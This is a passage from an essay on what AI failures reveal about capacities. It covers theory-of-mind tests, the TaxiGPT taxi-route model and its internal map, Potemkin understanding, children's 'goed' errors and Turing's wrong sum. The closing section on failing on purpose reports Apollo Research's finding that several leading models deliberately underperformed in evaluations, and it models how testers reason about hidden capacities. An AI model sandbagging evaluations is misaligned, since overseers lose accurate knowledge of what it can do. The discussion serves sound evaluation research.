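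Grzankowski and colleagues also object that people with a capacity often fail in predictable ways, as many do with the question about Moses and the Ark. Many people judge it more probable that two things are both true than that one of them is, which can't be right. Psychologists conclude that these people use a quick rule of thumb in some situations, not that they can't reason about probability. Similarly, people who study a list of words such as "bed", "tired" and "dream" later confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't there. This false memory resembles some of the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, and nobody takes it to show that people have no memory.

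These examples show that someone can have the capacity and still make a systematic error, but they don't show that people often get any particular story wrong. We need results like Strachan's, from people who took the same test, to show that.

Another objection is that whether a system has a capacity depends on how narrowly the capacity is defined. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of belief, a system that never feels it has no beliefs, but on a very loose definition even a chess computer has them. Similarly, GPT-4's failure with the transparent container is a failure of theory of mind if theory of mind includes knowing what people learn by looking, but it is mostly a failure of something else if theory of mind means only drawing conclusions from what a character knows. A critic should choose the definition before seeing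 which one the model fails.

The first step of the argument also assumes that a capacity shows itself in robust success. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls behaviour robust if small changes in the situation don't affect it, and points out that failure can be robust too. A walker with a good map will reliably get lost if she always holds it the wrong way round. A model that reliably answers "chocolate" might likewise represent what Sam can see but use that representation badly, and we can't tell from its answers alone whether it does.

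### What the tests should measure

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others that it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. Optimists mostly use the first meaning and critics the second, so both can be right about the same model.

This distinction also limits Ullman's second conclusion. To estimate how often a model will answer as people do, we need its average score on a representative set of stories, where one failure counts no more than any other result. But a single revealing story can be better evidence of how the model gets its answers than a hundred ordinary ones.

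Hu, Sosa and Ullman prefer the second question, but they are more cautious about altered stories than Ullman was in 2023. They accept that the alterations add other difficulties, and that a model which fails because it can't reason about transparency may still have theory of mind. The wording can also mislead. One altered story says that a hard drive's label "confusingly" describes the wrong files, which may lead a reader to expect somebody to be confused. They recommend stating what else each test requires, controlling for it, and measuring how well people do instead of assuming that they would all pass.

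They make an exception for models that could cause emotional or physical harm. The developer of such a model may reasonably insist on success in the most awkward cases, whatever the reason for a failure. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) adds that test designers should first specify what the capacity is, what it is not, and how behaviour should change when they make a task harder.

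A published test can also lose its value. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which developers update a model on the examples it failed without changing how it works. Ullman foresaw this and apologised in a footnote for probably spoiling his own stories for future researchers. A current model's success on them is weaker evidence of theory of mind than it would have been in 2023.

Nearly all the results on these stories come from models from 2022 and 2023, and some recent papers still report on those older models. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that GPT-4 did about as well as adults on questions about what one person thinks another believes a third knows. It did better than adults on questions with six levels of this nesting.

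It is harder for a model to succeed by remembering a story when it plays a game against an opponent who reacts. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 and 251 people on two such games. In the first, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to the player's choices, so it helps to anticipate what the program predicts the player will do. GPT-5 did about as well as people in this game. In the second, repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent and scored higher than people.

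Other models did much better in the employee game when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice first. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as people's, so its earlier low score had been weak evidence that it couldn't play well. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so a higher payoff was not always evidence of better mind-reading. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to score higher, so Gemini may have improved because it became harder to predict.

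## A taxi-route model: a failure explained from the inside

An AI system may fail even though what it has learned is accurate, like the walker who holds a good map the wrong way round. Its answers alone may not reveal this, but researchers can examine the internal states behind a failure and change them to see what happens. This work produces mechanistic evidence, which in 2026 changed the interpretation of a well-known failure by a model that gives taxi directions in Manhattan.

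### The case for a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a program could learn a city's layout from lists of directions. They represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW". They trained three models, built like GPT-2, to predict the next move without giving them a map. One was trained on shortest routes, one on routes that allowed for traffic, and one on 91 million random walks.

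The random-walk model, later nicknamed TaxiGPT, made legal turns about 99% of the time. A turn is legal if a street leads in the chosen direction. But legal moves can be weak evidence that a model keeps track of its situation. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, so the guess rate is close to 1.

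They therefore devised harder tests. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. TaxiGPT treated such routes as equivalent only half the time. They also reconstructed a map from 6,400 of its routes, adding a street whenever it made a move that no real street allowed. The map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Finally, the researchers forced detours. Three quarters of the time, they replaced the model's chosen move with the legal move it rated least likely. Only 51% of its routes were then valid.

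Vafa and colleagues considered whether TaxiGPT might have a good map and only make occasional slips. To check, they added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as TaxiGPT's errors, and reconstructed a map from the altered routes. It looked much more like Manhattan than the map reconstructed from TaxiGPT's routes. They concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

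### Finding the map inside

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same random-walk model. At each step of a route, the model holds a list of 1,600 numbers, which its 48 layers revise in turn. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that represents something, such as a particular intersection. To find an intersection's feature, the researchers averaged the numbers over many visits to that intersection and subtracted the average for all intersections.

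They then took new rides and checked which feature best matched the model's numbers at each point. For 99.6% of intersections, the best match identified the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time.

Information that researchers can read from a model may not affect its behaviour. To test whether it did here, they used an intervention, which means they changed the model's internal numbers while it was running. They took the taxi to an intersection one move from its destination, subtracted that intersection's feature, and added the feature of a second intersection, from which a different move would reach the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the move that was right for the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the researchers used features of random intersections.

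A map also has to show how intersections are connected. In the street test, the researchers inserted an intersection's feature, gave the model a move and measured which of 4,516 intersection features grew most. The correct next intersection's feature ranked first for 76.6% of the streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. They also trained a simple readout to predict from the model's numbers where each legal move would lead. It was right 89.2% of the time at intersections it had not been trained on.

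Beckmann and colleagues also found a "goal compass" in the model, a circular pattern that encodes the direction of the destination, typically to within about 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a new direction, the taxi headed that way. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the share of 18-to-32-move trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

### How a good map led to illegal moves

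The model's features for thousands of intersections share a small part of its internal space, so they overlap, and activating one partly activates others. Normally the signal for the taxi's true position is by far the strongest. If that signal weakens while noise grows, the feature for a wrong intersection can become the most active. The model may then choose a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position.

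Many of these confusions are harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, so a model that mistakes one for another usually still makes a legal move. It can then recover its position using the features of the last few intersections.

The tests made harmful confusions more likely. In the routes used to reconstruct the map, the destination was typically 32 moves away, compared with nine in training. TaxiGPT had learned from random walks, so it wandered and was often still far from the destination late in the trip. Positions at least 60 moves into a trip and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in these longer ones. However, 57% of the departures from the street network happened there. Forced detours pushed the taxi into similar situations.

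To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues weakened the position signal and added noise at points where the model had its position right, and it began to choose illegal moves. In real failures, removing the noise just before an illegal move cut the probability the model gave to such moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. They then strengthened the signal for the true position after every move and repeated the tests.

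| Test | Original model | Signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Long trips without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Forced-detour trips completed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Equivalent routes treated alike | 52% | 69% |

The researchers retested the model with the suspected cause of failure removed. They told it where the taxi was, which is a lot of help, but it still had to use its own map to work out which moves were legal.

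The results also show why the test with equivalent routes was misleading. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the model had correctly placed the taxi at the same intersection after both routes. The errors came later, during the long continuations.

Vafa and colleagues' check for occasional slips had a similar weakness, because it covered only errors scattered at random. TaxiGPT's errors cluster late in long trips and often fit some other intersection, so they may distort a reconstructed map much more than random errors would. The Apple researchers who tested models on puzzles likewise ruled out random word choice but not inaccuracies inside the model.

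### What the failures were evidence of

The failures remain good evidence that TaxiGPT could not navigate reliably, since it failed 28% of the detour trips even with the strengthened signal. The failures are much weaker evidence about its map, as a comparison with the other two models shows.

| Model trained on | Detour trips completed | Street connections read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks (TaxiGPT) | 63.1% | 89.2% |
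| Shortest routes | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Routes allowing for traffic | 0.2% | 12.2% |

These figures give a rough estimate of the detour test's error rates. The model with a good map fails 37% of the time (the slip rate), while those with poor maps pass at most 0.2% of the time (the guess rate). Using these rates, a tester who gave a new model a 50% chance of having a good map should lower that to 27% after one failed trip, or raise it to 99.7% after one completed trip. TaxiGPT's successes on detours were therefore stronger evidence for a map than its failures were against one.

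Three models are a tiny sample, and the two besides TaxiGPT were trained only on fairly direct routes, which would make detours harder for them whatever their maps were like. Nobody had measured the maps in 2024, but Vafa and colleagues had already found that TaxiGPT completed about half of the hardest detour trips and the other two models completed none.

Those other models do seem to have poor maps. The method that reliably located the taxi in TaxiGPT worked at only 12.7% and 17.1% of their intersections. Yet the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips, so finding good routes did not guarantee a good map.

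### Whether a map is enough

One could object that a map the system can't use under pressure doesn't amount to understanding the city. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, defends the general view that understanding should enable successful action. He asked a language model to adjust the settings for training a neural network and explain its choices. Measurements supported 90% of its explanations, but only 60% of its changes improved the results. In one case it correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its remedy increased the error by about 50%. Chacón Sartori concludes that neither a correct explanation nor a successful action is enough for understanding, and that the explanation must also guide the action.

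TaxiGPT partly meets this standard. The edits to its position showed that its map guides its moves, and it completes most long trips without an illegal turn. It resembles a taxi driver who knows every street but loses track of where she is after an hour of diversions. Most people would say that she knows the city, though they might not rely on her during roadworks. TaxiGPT is slightly worse off than the driver, because it can't look at a street sign and has to work out its position from its moves so far. Keeping track of one's position is a large part of using a map, and if understanding a city includes this ability, TaxiGPT's understanding is incomplete.

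Queloz and Beckmann, who helped write the taxi study, accept much of this objection in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its internal machinery is, from its hold, which is how reliably the model applies that machinery and bases its output on it. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case only if sound machinery, correctly applied, produces the output. So TaxiGPT doesn't understand what it is doing when it loses its place and makes an illegal turn, even though it has a good map of Manhattan.

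### Sound machinery, wrong answer

Queloz and Beckmann describe four ways in which a model can have sound machinery and still fail:

- The machinery stays unused. Llama-3, for example, does arithmetic partly with rules of thumb that switch on only for certain ranges of numbers.
- The model misapplies it, as TaxiGPT does when it consults the right map at the wrong intersection.
- Less reliable mechanisms outvote it.
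- The model has too little computation to use it, a limit that Millière and Rathkopf also describe.

Their examples of outvoting come from logic and computer code. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Its early layers favour B, repeating the first premise. A later attention head, a component that moves information between words, suppresses B because it has appeared twice, and other heads carry C to the end. The model could still do the task when the researchers disabled all the other attention heads, but did worse when they disabled these.

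The model needed the same components when the letters stood for real things, as in an argument from the premises that all pilots are people and all people are blond. But other components, which carry everyday knowledge, then also influenced the answer. Queloz and Beckmann interpret this as a sound logical procedure that knowledge about the world can override. Kim and colleagues, more cautiously, think the model learned a method that transfers between subjects, but that it is not abstract logic because beliefs interfere with it so easily.

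*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on unfinished lines of code that needed between one and four closing brackets. All seven made no errors when one or two were needed, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% when four were needed. The paper also measured how well each component would do on its own. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten of the more reliable heads raised accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%.

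The model's score of 0% was compatible with having most of the machinery for the task, so it didn't prove that the model couldn't do it. Rai and colleagues used the correct answers to choose which heads to strengthen, so some of the improvement may reflect their selection. Selection can't explain all of it, because the same heads had to work for every number of brackets and the final test used new examples. However, the examples differed only in the number of brackets and the three-digit number inside them.

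The method doesn't always work. It didn't fix GPT-2 Small's failure with four brackets, and when Rai and colleagues tried it on arithmetic, GPT-2 XL's score on addition stayed at 0%. These negative results are some evidence that the models lacked the machinery for these tasks, though a different intervention might have revealed it.

### Explaining a rhyme and breaking it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that seems harder to excuse. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, alternate lines rhyme. Then, when completing a poem, it ended a line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

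Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work for people because a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose a misunderstanding. For example, a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write faulty haikus. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person does, it may answer the same questions correctly and still lack the concept. As with the theory-of-mind stories, the guess rate may be low for people and high for models.

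They tested this on seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, the models still failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met set conditions, and just as often at editing one as asked. Their failure score for recognising examples was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than chance, so they got about 27% of the yes-or-no recognition questions wrong.

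Queloz and Beckmann reply that GPT-4o does have something behind its façade. The model could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that its own words broke it, so the relevant knowledge was available for some tasks. We can't tell from the poem whether the mechanism for applying that knowledge was missing, unused, misapplied or overridden by other mechanisms.

Both sides agree that a model's correct definition of a concept is a poor guide to whether it can use the concept, but they disagree about what a failure to use it shows. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model understands a concept only if it judges every example correctly. This seems too strict, since people who can define a sonnet sometimes misjudge one. The researchers argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the errors the models made, but they didn't give people the same test.

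Queloz and Beckmann's reading of the rhyme failure has less direct support than their account of TaxiGPT, because nobody has traced that failure inside GPT-4o. One of their possible explanations, too little computation, doesn't fit the wider results well, because the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed about as often as the other models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates may not apply to current models.

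### What a doctor needs to know

The choice between these readings matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a model. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who asks an AI about a puzzling patient and gets an intriguing diagnosis. She can't tell from a score of 95% on a medical benchmark whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes and symptoms fit together or relies on shortcuts that will fail in this unusual case.

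Different kinds of failure also call for different precautions. If the model doesn't properly understand the disease, asking again won't help. If it does understand the disease but loses track in long cases, as TaxiGPT does on long trips, a short summary of the main findings might get a better answer. If it overlooks rare diseases in favour of common ones, she could ask about the rare ones directly. If it ran short of computation, it might need only more room to reason.

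Researchers have observed such a grasp in one case. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is dangerous. The description never named the condition, but a feature for it was active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. As Queloz and Beckmann note, this justifies trusting the model only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

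The doctor can't inspect the model herself, but she can reword the case in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, change a detail that should, and check whether the model's answers to related questions are consistent. The doctor still needs to know how often the model is right in similar cases, because a wrong diagnosis does the patient the same harm whatever caused it. Knowing the mechanism behind the model's answers can help her judge which cases are similar.

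### Mechanistic tests have error rates too

A test of a model's internal states can also give a positive result when the capacity is absent. Beckmann and colleagues trained a readout to predict each intersection's latitude and longitude from TaxiGPT's numbers, and it captured about 99% of the variation. But the same kind of readout captured about half of the variation when used on an untrained model. In the model trained on shortest routes, one readout found the taxi's position 92% of the time. Yet editing the patterns it relied on changed the next move as intended only about 21% of the time, so information that is easy to read may have little influence on behaviour.

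Mechanistic tests can also miss a capacity. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller taxi model through its training. Counting a top-five place as correct, its score on the street test fell from 59% to 32%, while a readout of the same street connections improved from 72% to 83%. They now treat a high score on the street test as evidence that a model represents the streets, but don't treat a low score as evidence against it.

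Another risk is identifying a capacity with the first mechanism researchers find for it, which Queloz and Beckmann call the localisation fallacy. When a known circuit (a set of components that together carry out a procedure) is inactive, another may be performing the same task. They cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which ran 20 searches of GPT-2 and found several circuits with little overlap that could each do the same task.

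They also warn against assuming that a model lacks understanding because it uses rough shortcuts. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude estimates that the answer is near 92 and separately works out that it ends in 5. Neither shortcut would be enough alone, but together they give 95. (Asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, so its own explanation is no guide to the mechanism.)

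TaxiGPT is also an unusually easy case. It has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots, and its world is a fixed set of intersections where every move has one definite result. The researchers used the true street map to find the model's features, but there is no comparable map of medicine or of other people's minds. Queloz and Beckmann reply that nobody needs to reconstruct a whole model to learn how it handles one kind of task, and that studying small models is enough to prove what such networks can learn. But we can't infer from this how often a larger model fails despite having sound internal mechanisms.

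## Errors that count in favour of a capacity: "goed" and Turing's wrong sum

Many English-speaking children say "went" correctly for months and then begin to say "goed" as well. Psychologists have usually concluded that these children's English is improving, although a test that counted only right answers would show it getting worse. Adults don't say "goed", so a child is unlikely to have copied it. She seems to have worked out how English normally forms the past tense and applied the pattern to a verb that doesn't follow it.

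### Wugs, tasses and a man who ricks

A child who says "walked" may have used the pattern or may just remember the word. Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, got round this by inventing words, so that children could not have memorised the answers. She showed children aged four to seven a picture of a birdlike animal and told them it was a wug. Then she showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ...", and 91% said "wugs". When told about a man who knows how to rick, 73% said that yesterday he "ricked".

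The children's mistakes were informative too. While 91% could give the plural of "glass", only 36% could do the same for the invented word "tass", and 62% said "one tass, two tass". Berko concluded that the children had rules, but not the same ones as adults. They could add an "s" or "z" sound to a new word, but not yet the extra syllable in "tasses".

In some cases the children used regular forms more often than the adults did. Three quarters of the adults gave "glang" or "glung" as the past tense of "gling", by analogy with verbs like "cling". Hardly any of the children did this, and most said "glinged". Only 17% of the children could give the past tense of "ring".

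### A lapse of memory and a rule

Psychologists call errors such as "goed" overregularisation. For *Overregularization in language acquisition*, Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992) collected 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs from the everyday speech of 83 children. The median error rate was only 2.5%, although other researchers have argued that such averages hide periods when some children make the error much more often. The errors began after a long period of correct forms, at about the time children stopped saying things like "Yesterday I walk". Children made the error less often with verbs whose irregular forms their parents used more often.

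Marcus and colleagues explain these findings with a memory for irregular forms and a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb. If a child remembers "went", the memory blocks the rule. If she can't retrieve it in time, the rule supplies "goed". The error therefore requires both a memory lapse and the rule. A child who had the lapse without the rule would probably say "go". Adults do the same with rare verbs. *Overregularization* (1990), an earlier version of the study, asks for the past tense of "shend", an old word meaning "to shame". The correct form is "shent", so anyone who answers "shended" has overregularised.

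### One mistake under two descriptions

Suppose that a child with the rule makes some error 15% of the time when she needs the past tense of "go", and says "goed" 10% of the time. A child without the rule makes some error 40% of the time but says "goed" only 0.5% of the time. A tester starts with 50% credence that a particular child has the rule. (All these figures are invented.)

| What the child says | With the rule | Without the rule | Credence in the rule afterwards |
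|---|---|---|---|
| "goed" | 10% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Some other error | 5% | 39.5% | 11% |
| "went" | 85% | 60% | 59% |

If the tester learns only that the child made an error, her credence should fall to 27%, because children without the rule make more errors. If she learns that the child said "goed", it should rise to 95%. These answers are consistent because any other error should lower her credence to 11%, and she expects 19% of errors to be "goed" and 81% to be something else. The average of 95% and 11%, weighted by those shares, is 27%.

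A tester can describe the same evidence as "the child said 'goed'" or as "the child made an error", and she needs a reason to choose one. The requirement of total evidence says that she should take into account everything she knows, so she should update on the most specific description she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) gives the example of a man who says his name is Fritz. His word is normally a good reason to believe him, but not for someone who also has evidence that he is a pathological liar. The tester can still ignore details that are equally likely whether or not the child has the rule, such as the day of the week, because they cancel out of the likelihood ratio.

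Specific descriptions also make it easier to cheat, because every mistake has some peculiar feature, and a system's defender can always say afterwards that only a capable system would have made exactly that mistake. The probabilities therefore need independent support. For "goed", some of it comes from Berko's experiment with invented words, in which children supplied past tenses they had never heard.

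The invented 10% is much higher than the rate Marcus and colleagues found, but this doesn't affect the argument. If the two chances of hearing "goed" were 2.5% and 0.125%, the ratio would still be 20 and the error would still raise the credence to 95%. Hearing anything else would lower it only from 50% to 49.4%, so a tester who didn't hear the error in a short conversation would learn almost nothing about the rule.

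### Networks that say "throwed"

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a simple neural network that overregularised verbs without containing any explicit rule. It linked units for the sounds of a verb to units for the sounds of its past tense, and adjusted the strengths of the links whenever it produced the wrong form. It first learned ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. The researchers then added 410 more, most of them regular, and the network began to overregularise verbs it had previously got right, before recovering with further training.

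Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the decline came from this sudden increase in regular verbs, which children don't experience. Regular verbs made up about half of the vocabulary of the children whose records they examined before, during and after the period of errors. The network also produced blends such as "ated", and got only about 67% of verbs right.

Later networks did much better. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tested one on verbs they had kept out of its training. Its only mistakes with irregular verbs were overregularisations such as "throwed". This is impressive, but it is closer to Berko's test than to "goed", because the network's training had not included "threw", whereas a child who says "goed" has often said "went" before.

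Researchers still disagree about how closely such networks resemble people. *Are we there yet?* (2019) concluded that there was too little evidence to call them good models of how people form words. *How do we get there?* (2022) tested transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Most of the transformers' errors came from confusing regular and irregular verbs, but their answers for invented verbs correlated only weakly with people's. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), which defends traditional linguistics, argues that networks have persistently failed to reproduce the pattern of children's errors.

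The networks add a third hypothesis. Suppose a tester gives equal credence to three possibilities: that a child has only memorised words, that she has an explicit rule, and that she has learned the general pattern as a network does. Suppose also that she would say "goed" 0.5% of the time if she had only memorised words, and 10% of the time in either of the other cases. Hearing "goed" then lowers the first possibility from 33% to 2% and raises the other two to 49% each. So it is strong evidence that the child can go beyond the words she has heard, but not evidence about whether she uses a rule to do it.

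Finer details of the errors might show how children produce past-tense forms. Marcus and colleagues found that children overregularised an irregular verb less often if it sounded like other irregular verbs, but not more often if it sounded like regular ones. They took this as evidence that children store irregular forms in something like a network and produce regular ones by rule.

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can create an invented word by choosing the numbers that represent it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, used this method to study how three small models choose between "a" and "an". They found a pattern in the numbers that distinguishes words starting with a vowel sound, including words with misleading spellings, such as "hour". They then made 500 invented words and varied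 only this pattern. The models could not have memorised answers for these words, yet they went from preferring "a" to preferring "an" as the pattern changed. Kim and Lee call this behaviour rule-like, but say that their experiments cannot settle whether the models apply a symbolic rule. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) studied a less regular part of English, the formation of nouns from adjectives, and found that analogy plays a bigger role in language models than researchers had thought.

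### Turing's wrong sum

In the sample conversation in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, a mathematician of Turing's ability is unlikely to have left the mistake there by accident. Fokker points out in *The Chess Example in Turing's Mind Paper is Really about Ambiguity* that a person would make exactly this mistake by forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column.

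Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he considers the objection that an interrogator could recognise a machine by its perfect arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He adds that a mechanical fault would probably show in an unsuitable choice of mistake.

The answer 105621 could have come from a person who slipped, or from a machine that found the right answer and altered it. Fokker also mentions Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that the machine might do arithmetic as people do and have made the mistake unintentionally. The error is therefore evidence that the answer didn't come from a machine that always gives its most accurate answer, but it doesn't distinguish a person from a good imitation of one.

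Turing's wrong sum, 105621, is much better evidence that the witness can add than that it can only estimate. Suppose a witness who can add has a 1% chance of missing the carry that would have made the answer 105721. A witness who can only estimate the sum picks at random from the 2,000 numbers closest to it, and so has a 0.05% chance of answering 105621. With these invented figures, the wrong answer raises a 50% credence that the witness can add to 95%. An answer such as 105138 would be strong evidence that the witness was only estimating, although a marker would score both answers as wrong.

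However, a mistake that looks human need not be a sign of ability. In 2014 people reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old boy whose second language was English, so judges attributed its bad grammar and gaps in knowledge to youth and inexperience. A program with poor language skills would make many such mistakes without being designed to, so they were no evidence that it could have done better.

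### Failing on purpose

A particular failure raises the credence in a capacity when a system that has the capacity is more likely to fail in that way:

P(this failure | H) > P(this failure | ¬H)

Capable systems don't have to fail more often overall. The imaginary children with the rule make fewer errors than those without it, but far more errors like "goed".

A motive to fail can also satisfy this condition. To test whether someone is faking memory loss, psychologists can show the person 20 pictures, then pair each one with a new picture and ask which of the two is familiar. Someone who remembers nothing will get about ten right by guessing, and has only a 0.6% chance of getting four or fewer. Suppose 10% of people who do remember would fake clumsily enough to score this low. A score of four or less would then raise the credence that a person remembers from 50% to 94%, because it is hard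 to avoid the right answers without knowing them.

AI systems can fail deliberately too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that several leading models had deliberately underperformed in some of its evaluations. Even so, failing a safety test isn't normally a sign of a dangerous capacity. Almost every system without the capacity fails a hard test, so a capable system can hardly be more likely to fail. The possibility of deliberate failure makes an ordinary failure weaker evidence against the capacity, but not evidence for it.

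Suppose that a tester gives a model a 50% chance of lacking some capacity, a 20% chance of having it and trying its best, and a 30% chance of having it and hiding it. A model without the capacity passes the test 1% of the time, one that tries passes 80% of the time, and one that hides the capacity always fails. (These figures are also invented.)

| | Before the test | After a failure | After a success |
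|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the capacity | 50% | 59% | 3% |
| Has it and tries | 20% | 5% | 97% |
| Has it and hides it | 30% | 36% | 0% |

After a failure, the tester should be more confident that the model is hiding the capacity, but less confident that it has the capacity at all. The credence that it has the capacity falls from 50% to 41%, because the failure nearly rules out the possibility that the model was capable and trying. These two claims are easy to confuse, so a tester may think that a failure has made a dangerous capacity more likely, when it has only made it more likely that any such capacity is hidden.

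A hypothesis that failure supports can still be tested, because conservation of expected evidence means that success must count against it. In this example, a success refutes the claim that the model was hiding the capacity on this test. A tester who takes a pass as proof that the model is dangerous, and a fail as proof that it is dangerous and cunning, repeats the witch-hunters' mistake of counting every outcome as evidence for the same claim.

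This applies when she distinguishes only success from failure. If she distinguishes kinds of failure, a success and one unusual kind of failure can both raise her credence, as "went" and "goed" did. But other failures must then lower it, and she has to say which ones before she sees the result.

A tester who refuses to do this learns little from a long run of failures. With the same figures, and if the results are independent for a given kind of model, ten failures in a row raise the credence that the model is hiding the capacity by only ten points, from 30% to 40%, because a model that lacks the capacity would almost certainly have failed all ten as well.
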